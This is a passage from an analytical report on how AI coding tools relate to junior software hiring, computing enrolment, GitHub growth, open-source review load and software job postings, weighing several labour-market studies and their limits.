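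These companies were 47 years old on average, and the tool mostly completed code and answered questions. The data end a month after OpenAI launched its coding agent, so the study can't show how agents have affected hiring since. It also can't establish whether companies cut junior hiring because Copilot had already saved them work or because managers expected it to.

### What job advertisements ask for

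*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) studied nearly all online job advertisements in the United States. It counted an advertisement as junior if it asked for at most three years' experience. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior software advertisements fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. The fall was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering, where AI could do much less of the work.

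Employers mostly asked for more experience in jobs with the same titles, rather than advertising more jobs with titles that had always required it. That alone could produce the fall in junior advertisements. Suppose employers post 100 junior and 100 senior advertisements, then raise the requirement in eight of the junior ones from three years to four. That leaves 92 junior and 108 senior advertisements, so the ratio of junior to senior falls by 15% even though no jobs have disappeared. A new graduate is still worse off, because eight more employers want experience she doesn't have.

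The remaining junior advertisements listed problem-solving, communication and attention to detail more often. They did not list specialised AI skills more often, so a beginner would not have met the new requirements by learning to build AI models. The relative fall in junior hiring was concentrated among larger employers, as one would expect from Raymond and Dillon's results.

Westby and colleagues found that employers asked juniors for more experience, while Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the experience of the juniors employers hired. The findings may differ because employers ask for more experience than they insist on, or because the change happened mainly at companies outside Raymond and Dillon's sample.

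The timing makes it harder to attribute the change in advertisements to AI. Advertisements for junior jobs fell behind almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, whereas hiring at Raymond and Dillon's companies took about five months to respond to a review. Few companies could have reorganised their teams around a chatbot within weeks. Some may have acted on what they expected AI to do, but technology companies were also cutting back after the pandemic boom. Comparing software developers with mechanical engineers doesn't remove the effect of that slump, though the comparison with other computing jobs removes some of it.

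A later report, *Computer Science Still Matters*, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a non-profit that runs programming courses. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, the share of software developer job advertisements asking for two years' experience or less fell from 19.3% in early 2022 to 14.1% in early 2026, while the share asking for ten years or more rose from 10.7% to 15.9%.

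The gap in advertised pay between senior and entry-level jobs also widened. Median pay rose by 26% for senior developers, from $137,000 to $173,000, and by 20% for entry-level jobs, from about $95,000 to $114,000, though entry-level pay had been falling since late 2025. If AI is replacing junior developers, one would expect both fewer junior openings and a wider pay gap.

However, advertisements for people with ten years' experience had already overtaken those for beginners by early 2023, when businesses were only starting to buy AI coding tools, so some of the shift must have had other causes. Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the report, agrees that companies had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. But Rao thinks this can't explain such a large decline, or why advertisements for paralegals and marketing assistants show the same pattern.

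About one advertisement in seven still asked for two years' experience or less, so Lichtenberg's claim that employers have "just stopped hiring people to learn on the job" goes too far.

### Young workers on company payrolls

Payroll records measure employment more directly than job advertisements do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed occupations. For example, if young people's employment had grown by 10% in the less exposed occupations, it would have fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

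As at Raymond and Dillon's companies, the gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. The widening is some of the best evidence against the view that young people are struggling only because firms overhired in 2021, since the effect of that overhiring should have been fading by 2026.

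The 19% covers other exposed occupations, such as customer service, as well as software development. It leaves out newcomers outside the age group, such as a 35-year-old who retrains as a developer. The study also compares occupations, so a slump that hit the exposed ones for some other reason would look like an effect of AI. Raymond and Dillon's estimates suggest that at least half of the fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024 had causes other than AI.

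Research in Denmark has found much less change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of workers in 11 occupations, including software development, to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours. This is good evidence that early AI tools did not harm people who already had jobs. But graduates who aren't hired have no pay or hours to record, so Danish developers could have kept their jobs and salaries even if beginners found it harder to get hired.

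### Firms that grew after buying AI

The strongest evidence that adopters hire more comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). Two of them work for Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, so it can see when a firm starts paying for AI. They matched 21,559 US firms to employment records that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. They argue that comparing firms is better than comparing occupations, because a measure based on occupations treats two firms with identical staff as equally exposed to AI even if only one of them uses it.

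The researchers divided the adopters by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months. The top third spent about $34 a month per employee and the rest about $3. Because adopters had been growing faster than other firms, the researchers compared each adopter with firms that hadn't yet adopted AI but later would.

Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders had on average 10.2% more employees, 12% more entry-level staff and 6.3% more entry-level engineers than expected from the comparison. The light spenders showed no clear change in any of these. The growth was statistically clear only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms.

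Firms that adopt later are a better comparison than firms that never do, but a firm still chooses when to buy AI. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire in the same few months. Venture capital could easily affect the comparison with firms that never adopted, since 34% of adopters had such backing, compared with 9.5% of those firms. The heavy spenders' total staff differed from the comparison firms' in three of the eleven months tested before adoption. The figures for entry-level engineers did not differ in any of those months, but a test of earlier months can't detect a plan to expand that begins when the firm buys AI.

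The size of the estimated effect is another reason for doubt. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so it was spending about $900 a month on AI at first. Eighteen months later, its estimated gain was 32%, or eight or nine extra employees. It may have been spending much more on AI by then, but a simpler explanation is that many of these firms were about to grow anyway.

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Raymond and Dillon in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (2026). They found that firms with Copilot were around 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hires. The new engineers had about 5% more skills outside programming and no fewer coding skills.

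*How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Probabl's interview with Carpanelli, describes a study that compared adopters among about 26,000 firms with similar firms that hadn't adopted, and concludes that AI coding assistants tend to increase hiring. The study itself reports only an association, which is the safer claim because firms that look alike in the records can have different plans. A firm that is about to expand its engineering team has more reason to buy Copilot.

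A firm can also become more likely to hire in a given month while hiring fewer people over the year. If it used to take on four juniors every January and now takes on one in each of three months, it is three times as likely to hire in a given month but hires three juniors a year instead of four. Raymond and Dillon found a change in how many technical workers companies hired, but no clear change in how often they hired them.

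### Why the studies disagree

Raymond and Dillon used Revelio's records and counted the same two seniority levels as junior as Kharazian and colleagues did, so differences in measurement can't explain much of their disagreement. Part of it probably comes from how they accounted for firms choosing whether and when to adopt AI. Companies in the Copilot study already had their review dates when the product went on sale to businesses, while Ramp's customers bought AI when it suited them. If growing firms tend to buy AI, the Ramp comparison will make AI look better for jobs than it is.

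The firms were also very different, so both results could be partly right. A software start-up with 27 employees may have more ideas for products than people to build them. If AI makes each product cheaper to build, the start-up can sell more and hire. A long-established insurer with 800 technical staff mostly maintains systems for its own use, and faster coding doesn't bring it many new customers. In terms of the earlier model, the start-up faces more elastic demand. Among Ramp's customers, the light spenders were larger, with 193 employees on average. After adopting AI, the entry-level share of their staff fell by half a percentage point, while the heavy spenders' share rose by 1.1 points.

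Small firms would have to hire about 15% more juniors to make up for cuts at large ones. This rough estimate assumes that the companies in the Copilot study make 38% of the country's junior software hires, in line with their share of the workforce. If 62% of those hires would have been at companies with Copilot, and these companies hire 40% fewer juniors, national junior hiring falls by about 9% (0.38 × 0.62 × 0.40) unless other employers hire more. The 40% is uncertain and applies to companies that adopted Copilot because of a review.

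Before they adopted AI, Ramp's heavy spenders employed only about 2% of the engineers at the firms in the sample, judging by the paper's averages. Even if AI caused all of their growth, it would add few jobs compared with what large employers may have cut.

Some graduates are finding work at firms that aren't technology companies. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) describes Jack Zemke, who sent out hundreds of applications before graduating from Tulane University. At a conference, he showed an AI search tool from a group project to an employee of a civil engineering firm, which then hired him to promote AI within the company. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. Universities told the reporters that more of their graduates were getting jobs like this, but nobody has counted these jobs to see whether there are enough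 to replace the junior jobs at large companies.

Surveys of executives mostly ask about total staff, so a finding that AI has had little effect is compatible with the evidence of fewer junior hires. The Atlanta Fed (2026) describes research in which US executives said AI had so far had little effect on employment at their firms, and expected it to reduce headcount by 1.2% over three years. Raymond and Dillon estimate that a company with Copilot makes about seven fewer junior hires a quarter in coding-heavy roles. That is about 28 a year, or 0.3% of the average company's 8,300 employees, so its chief executive could truthfully report no noticeable effect. The Stanford policy brief *What is really happening to jobs?* (SIEPR) similarly judges that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, but that the difficulties of new graduates may be partly due to AI.

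These staff counts don't show what has happened to most freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), an earlier study of Ramp's customers, found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers cut that spending after ChatGPT appeared and bought more AI. For every dollar they cut, they spent about three cents more on AI. Either AI did the same work very cheaply or the firms were also cutting back for other reasons. The figure covers all kinds of online freelance work, but small programming jobs are among the few that a person without a degree or experience can get.

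Researchers may be able to repeat the contract study for coding agents. Anthropic began selling a business version of Claude Code in August 2025, and the coding tool Cursor followed that October. Companies with existing software supplier contracts will again review them at different times, so some will get agents months before others. Once employment records for 2026 and 2027 are complete, comparing these companies could show whether agents reduce junior hiring more than Copilot did, and whether the cuts have spread to experienced developers.

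## Whether more people are trying to enter software work

Hiring records show how many newcomers employers took on, but not how many people wanted the jobs, so hiring could fall even as applications rise. If AI has made software work easier to enter, more people should be studying for it, teaching themselves or offering their services for the same pay. The number of American college students studying for it has fallen since 2024.

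### Computing enrolment since 2024

Undergraduate enrolment in computing at four-year US institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier, while overall undergraduate enrolment was 1.3% higher, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The decline was steeper in autumn, according to the center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects records from colleges that account for 97% of US enrolment.

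| Computing students, change on a year earlier | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year institutions | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Undergraduates at colleges that mostly award two-year degrees but also some bachelor's degrees | −3.6% | −9.3% | – |
| Two-year colleges | – | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Graduate students | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |
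| All undergraduates, any subject | +1.2% | +1.3% | +0.6% |

News reports sometimes mix up figures for different types of college. *Computer science enrollment is plunging* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares the 8.4% fall at four-year institutions with a 3.6% fall the previous autumn, so the decline appears to have more than doubled in a few months. But the 3.6% figure is for colleges that mostly award two-year degrees, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The decline at four-year institutions that autumn was 8.1%, which left about 606,000 students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026).

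A third figure for the same autumn, a drop of 11.2%, covers computer science alone, without related majors such as IT management. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) reports that the number of students fell from 232,539 in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025, which was still 39% more than in 2018.

The estimates for autumn 2026 cover only colleges that reported in every year compared, and the Clearinghouse will revise them in January. If the estimates hold, computing enrolment at four-year institutions has fallen by about a fifth in two years (0.919 × 0.876 ≈ 0.81), from roughly 660,000 to 530,000.

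Interest in computer science may have fallen further than enrolment. Some departments used to turn students away, so interest could drop there without leaving seats empty. At Williams College in Massachusetts, enrolment in computer science courses fell from 881 in 2024 to 645 in 2026, and the department's chair told MarketWatch that it no longer has to remove as many students from its introductory courses.

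### Where the students went

The 8.1% fall came to about 54,000 students. According to a news analysis quoted in Slashdot's *Fewer US College Students Major in CS. More Choose Data Science, Engineering*, this was the largest one-year drop in any major discipline since at least 2020.

The Clearinghouse's research director, Matthew Holsapple, thinks students are moving to more applied technical programmes rather than giving up on technology. Some clearly are. Data science and data analytics, which became separate majors in 2020, grew from a few hundred students to more than 35,000 by autumn 2025. But that growth averaged only about 7,000 students a year, so it probably explains only a small part of a one-year loss of 54,000.

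*The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* (Rumage, 2026) reports that enrolment also rose in engineering, by 7.3% overall and 13.8% in electrical engineering. University staff said that students considered engineering safer from AI. Some of these students will end up writing software, but they have chosen a degree that gives them other options. A student who switches to one of the new AI majors probably still wants a software job. In a Computing Research Association survey of 130 universities, AI programmes grew at 56%, while 62% reported a fall in computer science.

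The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. It reports that the number of new computer science students at bachelor's level fell by 12.9%, while the number of newly admitted bachelor's students across computing rose by 1.2%. Computing is a wider group that seems to include computer engineering and information studies. Either many students moved to those neighbouring majors or the two figures cover different departments.

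The graduate figures are harder to connect to AI. The Computing Research Association reports that computer science master's enrolment fell by about 26% and lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes. Visa problems are less likely to explain the undergraduate figures, because the number of international undergraduates in all subjects rose by 3.2% in autumn 2025 (National Student Clearinghouse, *Fall Undergraduate Enrollment Shows Overall Growth Despite Decline at Private Colleges*, 2026).

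### Why students react late

Damia Sargent started a computer science degree in 2023 at Neumont, a small college in Salt Lake City. She told MarketWatch that about half of her class had dropped out after three quarters. She graduated in 2026 with $96,000 of student debt and now works as a cashier while looking for a job as a web developer. Employment statistics count her as a cashier, though she is part of the supply of software workers.

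The departments in the Taulbee survey awarded a record 32,266 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2025, 48.5% more than five years earlier, because the large classes admitted during the boom were finishing. Large employers were cutting junior hiring at the same time, so beginners faced more competition for fewer jobs. They would have had some of this difficulty even without AI.

The Computing Research Association expects the number of computer science degrees to level off and then fall. The number has already fallen at Stanford, which awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026, a drop of almost 14% (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*).

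In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman used this kind of delay to explain why the United States kept swinging between too few new engineers and too many. Suppose 20% more students graduate than usual, which lowers starting pay by 10%. If each 1% drop in starting pay deters 1% of new students, the class that graduates four years later will be 10% smaller than usual. Its starting pay will be 5% higher than usual, which will attract a class 5% larger than usual, so each swing is half the size of the last. If students reacted twice as strongly, a 20% glut would lead to a 20% shortage, and the swings would never shrink.

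In Freeman's model, students assume that today's pay will last. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen later found that engineering students responded strongly to career prospects but seemed to look further ahead than current pay. If Ryoo and Rosen were right, gluts come mostly from changes in demand that students could not have predicted.

The reason students are avoiding computing matters for hiring around 2030, when students who started in 2026 will graduate. If they stayed away because hiring was poor, employers could run short of graduates once it recovers. Neumont's chief executive expects something like this, though he has a financial interest in attracting students. If they stayed away because they expect agents to do the work, and they are right, there will be no shortage. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, thinks both the layoffs and beliefs about AI have put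 students off, and enrolment figures can't separate the two.

After the dot-com crash, the number of American students newly choosing computer science also fell steeply, by roughly half between 2000 and 2007. The number of degrees kept rising until about 2004 because students who had enrolled during the boom were still graduating. Interest then recovered, and the number of computer science majors in the country quadrupled between 2005 and 2023, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*. But employers in those years still needed beginners to write code.

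Beginners' job prospects have got worse, which could have reduced enrolment even if AI has made programming easier to learn. But any extra people AI drew into computing degrees were too few to make up for those the job market put off.

### Routes without a degree

People do not seem to be skipping four-year computing degrees because they can now learn faster and more cheaply. If they were, computing should have held up better at two-year colleges, which are cheaper and quicker. Computing enrolment there fell by 12.3% in autumn 2026, almost exactly as much as at four-year institutions, while community colleges as a whole gained students. Students were not avoiding short courses in general, since enrolment in undergraduate certificates across all subjects had grown by 10.2% that spring.

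Boot camps are private courses that try to turn beginners into programmers within a few months. The education company 2U, one of the largest providers, announced in December 2024 that it would phase out its boot camps. Poor job prospects hurt boot camps more than universities, because boot camp students enroll mainly to get a job. But boot camps also compete with AI tools that explain code for free or for a small monthly fee, so their enrollment could fall even if just as many people are trying to learn programming.

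Merit America is a non-profit that helps low-paid workers without bachelor's degrees move into technology jobs. These are the kind of people whom a lower barrier to programming was supposed to help most. Connor Diemand-Yauman, who runs the organisation, told MarketWatch that students sense that the advice to learn to code no longer holds.

Freelance marketplaces show supply more directly, because they record who bids for which job. A researcher can compare the skills a job requires with those the bidder has been paid for before. For example, a graphic designer who bids for a job that needs page design, JavaScript and a database may have been paid for only one of the three skills, page design. If AI is lowering the barrier to programming, bids like hers should become more common for coding jobs than for jobs AI can't help with.

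More such bids would not by themselves show that AI has lowered the barrier to programming. Some firms cut their spending on freelancers after ChatGPT appeared, so the designer may be bidding for coding work because she can no longer find design work. The evidence would be stronger if bidders like her also won the jobs and their clients hired them again.

### 36 million new GitHub accounts

The figures that best support the idea of a rush into programming come from GitHub, the code-sharing site. GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), says more than 36 million people joined in the year to August 2025, bringing the total to over 180 million. India was the largest source, with 5.2 million new accounts. By July 2026 GitHub had more than 225 million accounts and was gaining about 4.5 million a month, up from 3 million a month the year before, according to *不写代码的人，正在涌入GitHub* ("People who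 don't write code are pouring into GitHub", 2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园.

The glossary of GitHub's 2025 report defines a developer as anyone with an account. The United States had 28 million accounts in 2025 and 1.7 million software developer jobs, or about 16 accounts for every job. 极客公园 compares GitHub's 225 million accounts worldwide with an estimated 36.5 million people who write code for a living. It also describes a popular new project that gives advice on living longer and wasting less money, presented much like a book.

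Far fewer people contribute code on GitHub than sign up. In August 2025 about 5.2 million people contributed in TypeScript or Python, the site's two most popular languages, which is roughly 3% of accounts. The share of accounts that are active is higher, because this count covers only public projects and most work on GitHub happens in private ones. The number of people contributing to an open-source project for the first time may be a better sign of new programmers. It reached a record 255,000 in March 2025, about one for every twelve accounts created in an average month.

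GitHub sign-ups jumped beyond the company's projections when it released a free version of Copilot in December 2024. Trying it required an account, and nearly 80% of new users tried Copilot in their first week, which would be about 29 million people. Many of them may have joined for the AI rather than to share code, though GitHub also had good reason to show Copilot to new users. A free tool is most useful to people who couldn't have paid for one, so some of these accounts probably belong to new programmers. GitHub says the free version accelerated sign-ups worldwide, but doesn't say how many people would have joined without it.

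The enrolment figures come from North America, so India deserves more weight than its 14% share of new accounts suggests. The supply of software workers could be shrinking in the United States while growing in India. IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026) reports that India added another two million accounts in just over the first three months of 2026. GitHub's 2025 report attributes the growth in India, Brazil and Indonesia to young populations, wider internet access and start-ups, which would have brought in new programmers even without AI. Employers may not have jobs for these new programmers, since companies that adopted Copilot did not clearly shift their hiring to India.

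GitHub's latest *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of code changes and attributes them to developers who build with agents. Agents make activity on the site a much worse measure of how many people are programming. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes proposed in September, up from 17% in March. GitHub recorded over five times as many commits in September as a year earlier, but the number of programmers is very unlikely to have grown fivefold.

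### Newcomers and open-source maintainers

Open-source projects have long given self-taught programmers a way into the field. A beginner fixes a small bug, an experienced maintainer reviews the fix, and the beginner gets free teaching and a public record of work to show employers.

GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* says AI has made this first step much easier by helping newcomers understand unfamiliar code and draft a fix. It has also brought maintainers many poor contributions, some of which would take longer to fix than to rewrite from scratch. Newcomers also ask the same questions repeatedly and report bugs that others have already reported. GitHub likens the volume to an attack on "human attention" and says that in many projects the time needed for reviews has grown faster than the number of maintainers.

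GitHub has little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it sells one of the tools responsible, but it gives no figures for the time maintainers spend. The comment counts in its 2025 report give some indication. Users opened 20% more pull requests and 11% more issues (reports of faults or requests for changes) than the year before, while the number of comments on them hardly changed, so each received about 15% fewer comments on average. Beginners may be getting less feedback, although some pull requests need no discussion.

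Suppose a maintainer can review ten contributions a week and receives ten, six of them good. AI then helps more people take part, and she receives thirty, ten of them good. If she still reviews ten and can't tell in advance which are good, she will find and accept only three or four good ones a week instead of six, even though more people are writing useful fixes.

GitHub recommends clear contribution guides and a defined path from contributor to reviewer to maintainer. Only 5.5% of public projects had such a guide in 2025. Maintainers use AI to sort incoming reports and spot duplicates, which saves time but doesn't give a beginner an experienced colleague.

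### Making software for another job

Some students are learning to make software with no plan to do it for a living. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes an eight-week summer programme at Colby College in Maine that required no programming experience and had 30 students with 23 majors or intended majors among them. Their projects included a tool that checks legal citations. David Watts, who directs the college's AI institute, gives the example of a psychology student who learns enough to build tools for behavioural health without becoming a software engineer. He still expects engineers to need programming, partly to tell when AI is wrong.

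Students like these would not be counted in computing enrolment, and they won't apply for junior developer jobs. They resemble many of the new GitHub users and the office workers who have taken up coding agents. The number of people like this seems to be growing quickly, while fewer Americans are preparing for software careers. Some of those who have left computer science have switched to data science or AI degrees that can still lead to a software job, but judging by the available counts, more seem to have chosen something else.

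## Whether demand for software grows fast enough to employ them

By late 2026 American employers were advertising more software jobs than in early 2025, but far fewer than in 2022. The number of people employed in software changed much less. Cheaper coding may have contributed to these changes, but so may interest rates, tax law and the rush to build AI products.

### The rebound in job advertisements

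Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported in July 2026 that US software job postings had risen almost 15% since Anthropic launched Claude Code in late February 2025, while total postings had fallen 7%. But software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level of February 2020, while total postings were at about the same level as then. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, followed Indeed's data to 9 October and found software postings up 28% since May 2025.

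Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, which Indeed takes as a sign that employers mainly want experienced people. But senior roles also made up 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026, according to another report by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). If postings grew by 14% over the year, as Indeed's chief economist told Fortune in May, senior postings rose by about 14% and the others by about 13%, so the rebound hardly changed the share of senior roles. The others include mid-level jobs, so postings for beginners could still have fallen.

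Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, though some of these were also counted among the senior roles. A company that wants to add an AI assistant to its product needs developers however much code costs, so some of the rebound probably comes from the AI boom rather than from cheaper coding.

The job site Indeed also found that the occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026 but recovered the most in the final year. The company suggests that AI may be moving from destroying jobs to creating them. A simpler explanation is that the occupations that had fallen furthest had the most postings to regain.

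Technology companies have seen less of a rebound. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), which uses data on more than 9,000 of them worldwide, found that open engineering roles grew by only 2.5% in the past year, after 15% in 2025 and 29% in 2024. If both sources are right, much of the recent growth must be at other employers, such as banks and manufacturers. *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), by the trade association CompTIA, supports this.

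Since January 2024, openings at technology companies have risen by 44%, while hiring of engineers in the United States has fallen by 17%. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky thinks good engineers have become harder to find. Employers may also have become choosier, or may be advertising jobs they don't intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by the recruiting software company Greenhouse that 18–22% of the postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". That share is too small to explain the gap. Even if a fifth of openings were fake in 2026 and none had been in 2024, genuine openings would have risen by 15% while hiring fell.

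### Most of the fall came before ChatGPT

Software job postings peaked on 28 February 2022, at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. They had fallen 39% by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later, which Pallás calculates was 53% of the total fall. On an index where February 2020 is 100, postings fell from about 230 to 140 before ChatGPT, and then to about 60 after it.

AI tools can't have caused much of the first part of the decline, and its causes continued after ChatGPT appeared. One cause was rising interest rates. Starting two weeks after the peak, the US central bank raised its main rate from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half. Higher rates discourage software projects because companies pay for development years before they earn the money back. Suppose a company would spend $1 million on developers this year and expects to get back $1.2 million in five years. That is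 a good investment when money in the bank earns almost nothing. At 5.33% a year, the same $1 million would grow to about $1.3 million with no risk, so the company doesn't start the project.

Another cause was the pandemic hiring boom, which left companies with enough developers that they could stop hiring for a while even if they wanted as much software as before.

The third was a change in tax law. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it all in the year they paid them. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent it all on developers made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five years began halfway through that year. It owed 21% corporate tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000, and had no profit to pay it from. It could deduct the rest in later years, but a small firm might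 have to let a developer go in the meantime. Pallás found no serious study of how much this affected hiring.

The same causes make it hard to attribute the rebound to AI. The central bank began cutting rates in September 2024, and Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Claude Code came out between the two. The job site Indeed acknowledges that the timing doesn't prove causation but calls it a coincidence "that cannot be ignored".

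### How many people have software jobs

Employment fell far less than job advertising did. There is no official monthly count of software developers, so analysts often use employment in the computer systems design industry, which writes software and runs computer systems for other organisations, as a proxy. According to Pallás, the industry employed 2.48 million people at its peak in March 2023 and 2.36 million in September 2026, a fall of 5%. FRED's *All Employees, Computer Systems Design and Related Services* gives 2.37 million for October, without seasonal adjustment. Employers mostly stopped recruiting instead of dismissing people, which protected existing workers but made it harder for anyone else to get a job.

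Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that some missing engineers might have started businesses. In this industry, at least, self-employment hasn't made up for the lost jobs. FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, which includes self-employed people without a registered company, also fell from 2.62 million in 2023 to 2.58 million in 2025.

Employment in the computer systems design industry is an imperfect measure of software developer employment, though. The industry also employs accountants and salespeople, and only 29% of software developers work in it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Across all industries, developer jobs grew 1.4%, from 1,693,800 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *National Employment Trends*) to 1,717,800 in 2025, while computer systems design shrank.

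Developers seem to be spreading out from technology firms into the rest of the economy. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reports that the information sector, which includes software publishers as well as film studios and telephone companies, lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026 and is back to its 2015 size. It adds that many of these workers moved to workplaces in other sectors to do similar work. Employment at technology companies alone therefore gives too gloomy a picture of the occupation.

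### Why programmers and developers diverge

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers to grow and the number of computer programmers to shrink. It publishes new ten-year projections every year.

| Projection period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–34 | +16% | −6% |
| 2025–35 | +10% | −7.3% |

The latest programmer figure comes from Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's data.

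The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines programmers as workers who mostly write code. In *Computer Programmers*, it expects companies to automate repetitive programming tasks, with AI among other tools, and to pass some of the harder tasks to software developers. So part of the decline in programmer jobs is work moving from one job title to another, and a programmer who learns to design software may become a developer.

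The number of programmers also began falling long before AI could write code. FRED's household survey series for full-time programmers fell by 38% between 2000 and 2019, to 425,000. It was 325,000 in 2024 and 352,000 in 2025. Programmers are now such a small group that their losses hardly affect the total. In its 2024–34 projections, the Bureau expected 7,200 fewer programmers and about 268,000 more developers.

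However, the forecast for developers has become much less optimistic. That edition projected 1,961,400 developers in 2034. The new one, published in August 2026, projects 1,892,600 in 2035, which is 68,800 fewer despite the extra year.

The Bureau still expects strong demand, because companies need protection against attacks and software for AI, robots and connected devices. But in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* it calls AI's effects on employment "highly uncertain" and warns that high exposure to AI isn't a forecast of decline. TechInformed reports that web developers and customer service representatives are both in the highest of the Bureau's four exposure categories. The Bureau projects growth of nearly 4% for web developers and a fall of 5% for customer service representatives. These projections are informed judgements about demand, so they can't be used as evidence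 that it will grow.

### Australia, Europe and India

In Australia, the number of people employed in software development has grown by 25% since November 2022, to about 199,000, according to a government study described in Information Age's *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026). Australian employers had the same AI tools as American ones, and Australia's central bank also raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. AI and higher interest rates therefore do not necessarily reduce the number of developers.

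That total doesn't show how beginners are doing. Andrew Lai, who wrote the article, runs a government-funded centre for AI adoption. When his firm advertised for junior developers, it had plenty of applicants, but few could show anything they had made with AI. This is one employer's experience, but it conflicts with the worry that sample projects have lost their value because anyone can make one.

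Indeed found that software's share of all job postings has been rising in most of the large economies it tracks, with Germany and France as the exceptions. The trend is most consistent in English-speaking countries, which Indeed thinks may have adopted coding agents earlier. A rising share is weaker evidence of growing demand than a rising number of software postings, because the share can also rise when employers advertise fewer jobs of other kinds.

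India would be a particularly useful place to test whether demand grows fast enough. Its large software services firms sell routine coding, testing and maintenance to foreign clients, and have long hired tens of thousands of graduates for this work. If clients responded to cheaper coding by ordering much more of it, these firms should be among the first to grow. But Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2% of its staff, or about 12,000 people. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch, not AI. The cuts are weak evidence because they come from one firm early in the spread of coding agents, and clients may also have moved work to rival suppliers or to their own offices in India.

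### More apps, hardly more downloads

The clearest sign that people are making more software is the growth in new apps on Apple's App Store. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 424,000 new apps in 2023, 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025. Growth accelerated in early 2026. Tilley's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reports an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower of 235,800 new apps in the first quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Appfigures put the rise at 60%, according to MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*.

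The recent growth in app releases is partly a recovery. Sensor Tower's percentages imply that developers released nearly 890,000 apps in 2016, without language models. Releases in 2025 were still well below that number, though 2026 would slightly exceed it if the pace of the early months lasted all year.

Demand for apps has grown much more slowly than supply. TechSpot reports that app downloads grew by only 3% in 2025 and 2% in early 2026. Malo, Yu and Qiu, at the University of Utah, note that Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found more new apps across several software marketplaces without a matching rise in total use.

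More apps can also mean very little extra paid work. Appfigures counted 109,000 more app releases in 2025 than in 2024. If each extra app took two days to make with a coding agent, together they took about 950 person-years of work worldwide, while the United States alone has 1.7 million developers. Many of the new makers have other jobs and won't earn anything from their apps. New companies would be better evidence, but only if they hire, because a founder with an agent can now start a software business alone.

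Organisations are also making software for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. Of these, 32% said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey didn't establish how much money this saved or whether the replacements worked.

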